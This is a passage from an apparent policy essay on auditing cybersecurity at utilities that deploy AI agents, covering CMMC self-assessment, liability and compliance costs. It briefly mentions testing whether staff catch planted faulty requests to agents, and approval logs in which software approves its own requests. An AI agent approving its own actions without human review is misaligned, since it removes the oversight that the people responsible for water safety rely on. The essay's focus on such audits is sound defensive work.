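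Contractors must still assess themselves, and they can still be sued for a false score under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of a false statement. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* advises them to take as much care as they would with an outside audit. Legal liability could keep self-assessment honest without requiring many outside assessors, but the Act covers only companies that deal with federal money. Liability can also make companies less candid, because a register entry such as "false: limit raised from 2.0 to 5.0" would help anyone suing them. A regulator could encourage candour by promising not to penalise a company for a problem it reported and fixed within, say, 90 days.

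The federal government has shown little interest in compulsory rules. In March 2026, Cairncross said the administration didn't want to push a "compliance checklist" on industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Prioritizes Protection Against ‘Foreign Adversaries’* (2026). In September, he rejected a "top-down regulatory regime" for AI, MeriTalk's *Cairncross* reports. He has since left, and Democrats, who have called the administration too deferential to technology companies, take control of Congress in January. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and industry groups sued.

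A narrow requirement would be easier to defend than a compulsory audit of everything. A regulator could require only utilities whose agents can affect a physical process to report each year how many planted faulty requests their staff stopped and how long it took to revoke an agent's access. Small utilities could share a visiting audit team. The regulator would learn more from these results than from a certificate.

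### Is it one more layer of paperwork?

Security staff already answer questionnaires from insurers, customers and regulators, often about the same controls. They may reasonably expect an assumption register to become another document that someone updates the week before a meeting. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* quotes Davies as saying of the Pentagon's CMMC scheme that "Compliance doesn't equal security", and reports that he described compliance as a check at one point in time.

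The costs she was dealing with were large. The same article gives official estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. The two groups face somewhat different requirements, but dropping the assessor would probably leave most of the cost in place, likely because much of it comes from preparation.

The audit can be small and can remove other work. This is a better reply than Nguyen's, which is that these are questions of governance, not compliance, because relabeling the questions doesn't reduce the work. A test that took less than a minute showed the water company that its dose limit could be changed remotely. The company could also use the results to drop controls that do nothing. If an approval log only records software approving its own requests, staff can stop compiling it for the auditors.

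The objection becomes valid if the audit stops changing anything. Each year, the risk committee could ask which decisions the audit had altered, such as a permission withdrawn, a repair brought forward or a report abolished. If it had altered none for two years in a row, the committee should first have someone outside the team repeat a few of the tests. If they got the same results, the committee could limit the audit to the assumptions whose failure could make people ill.
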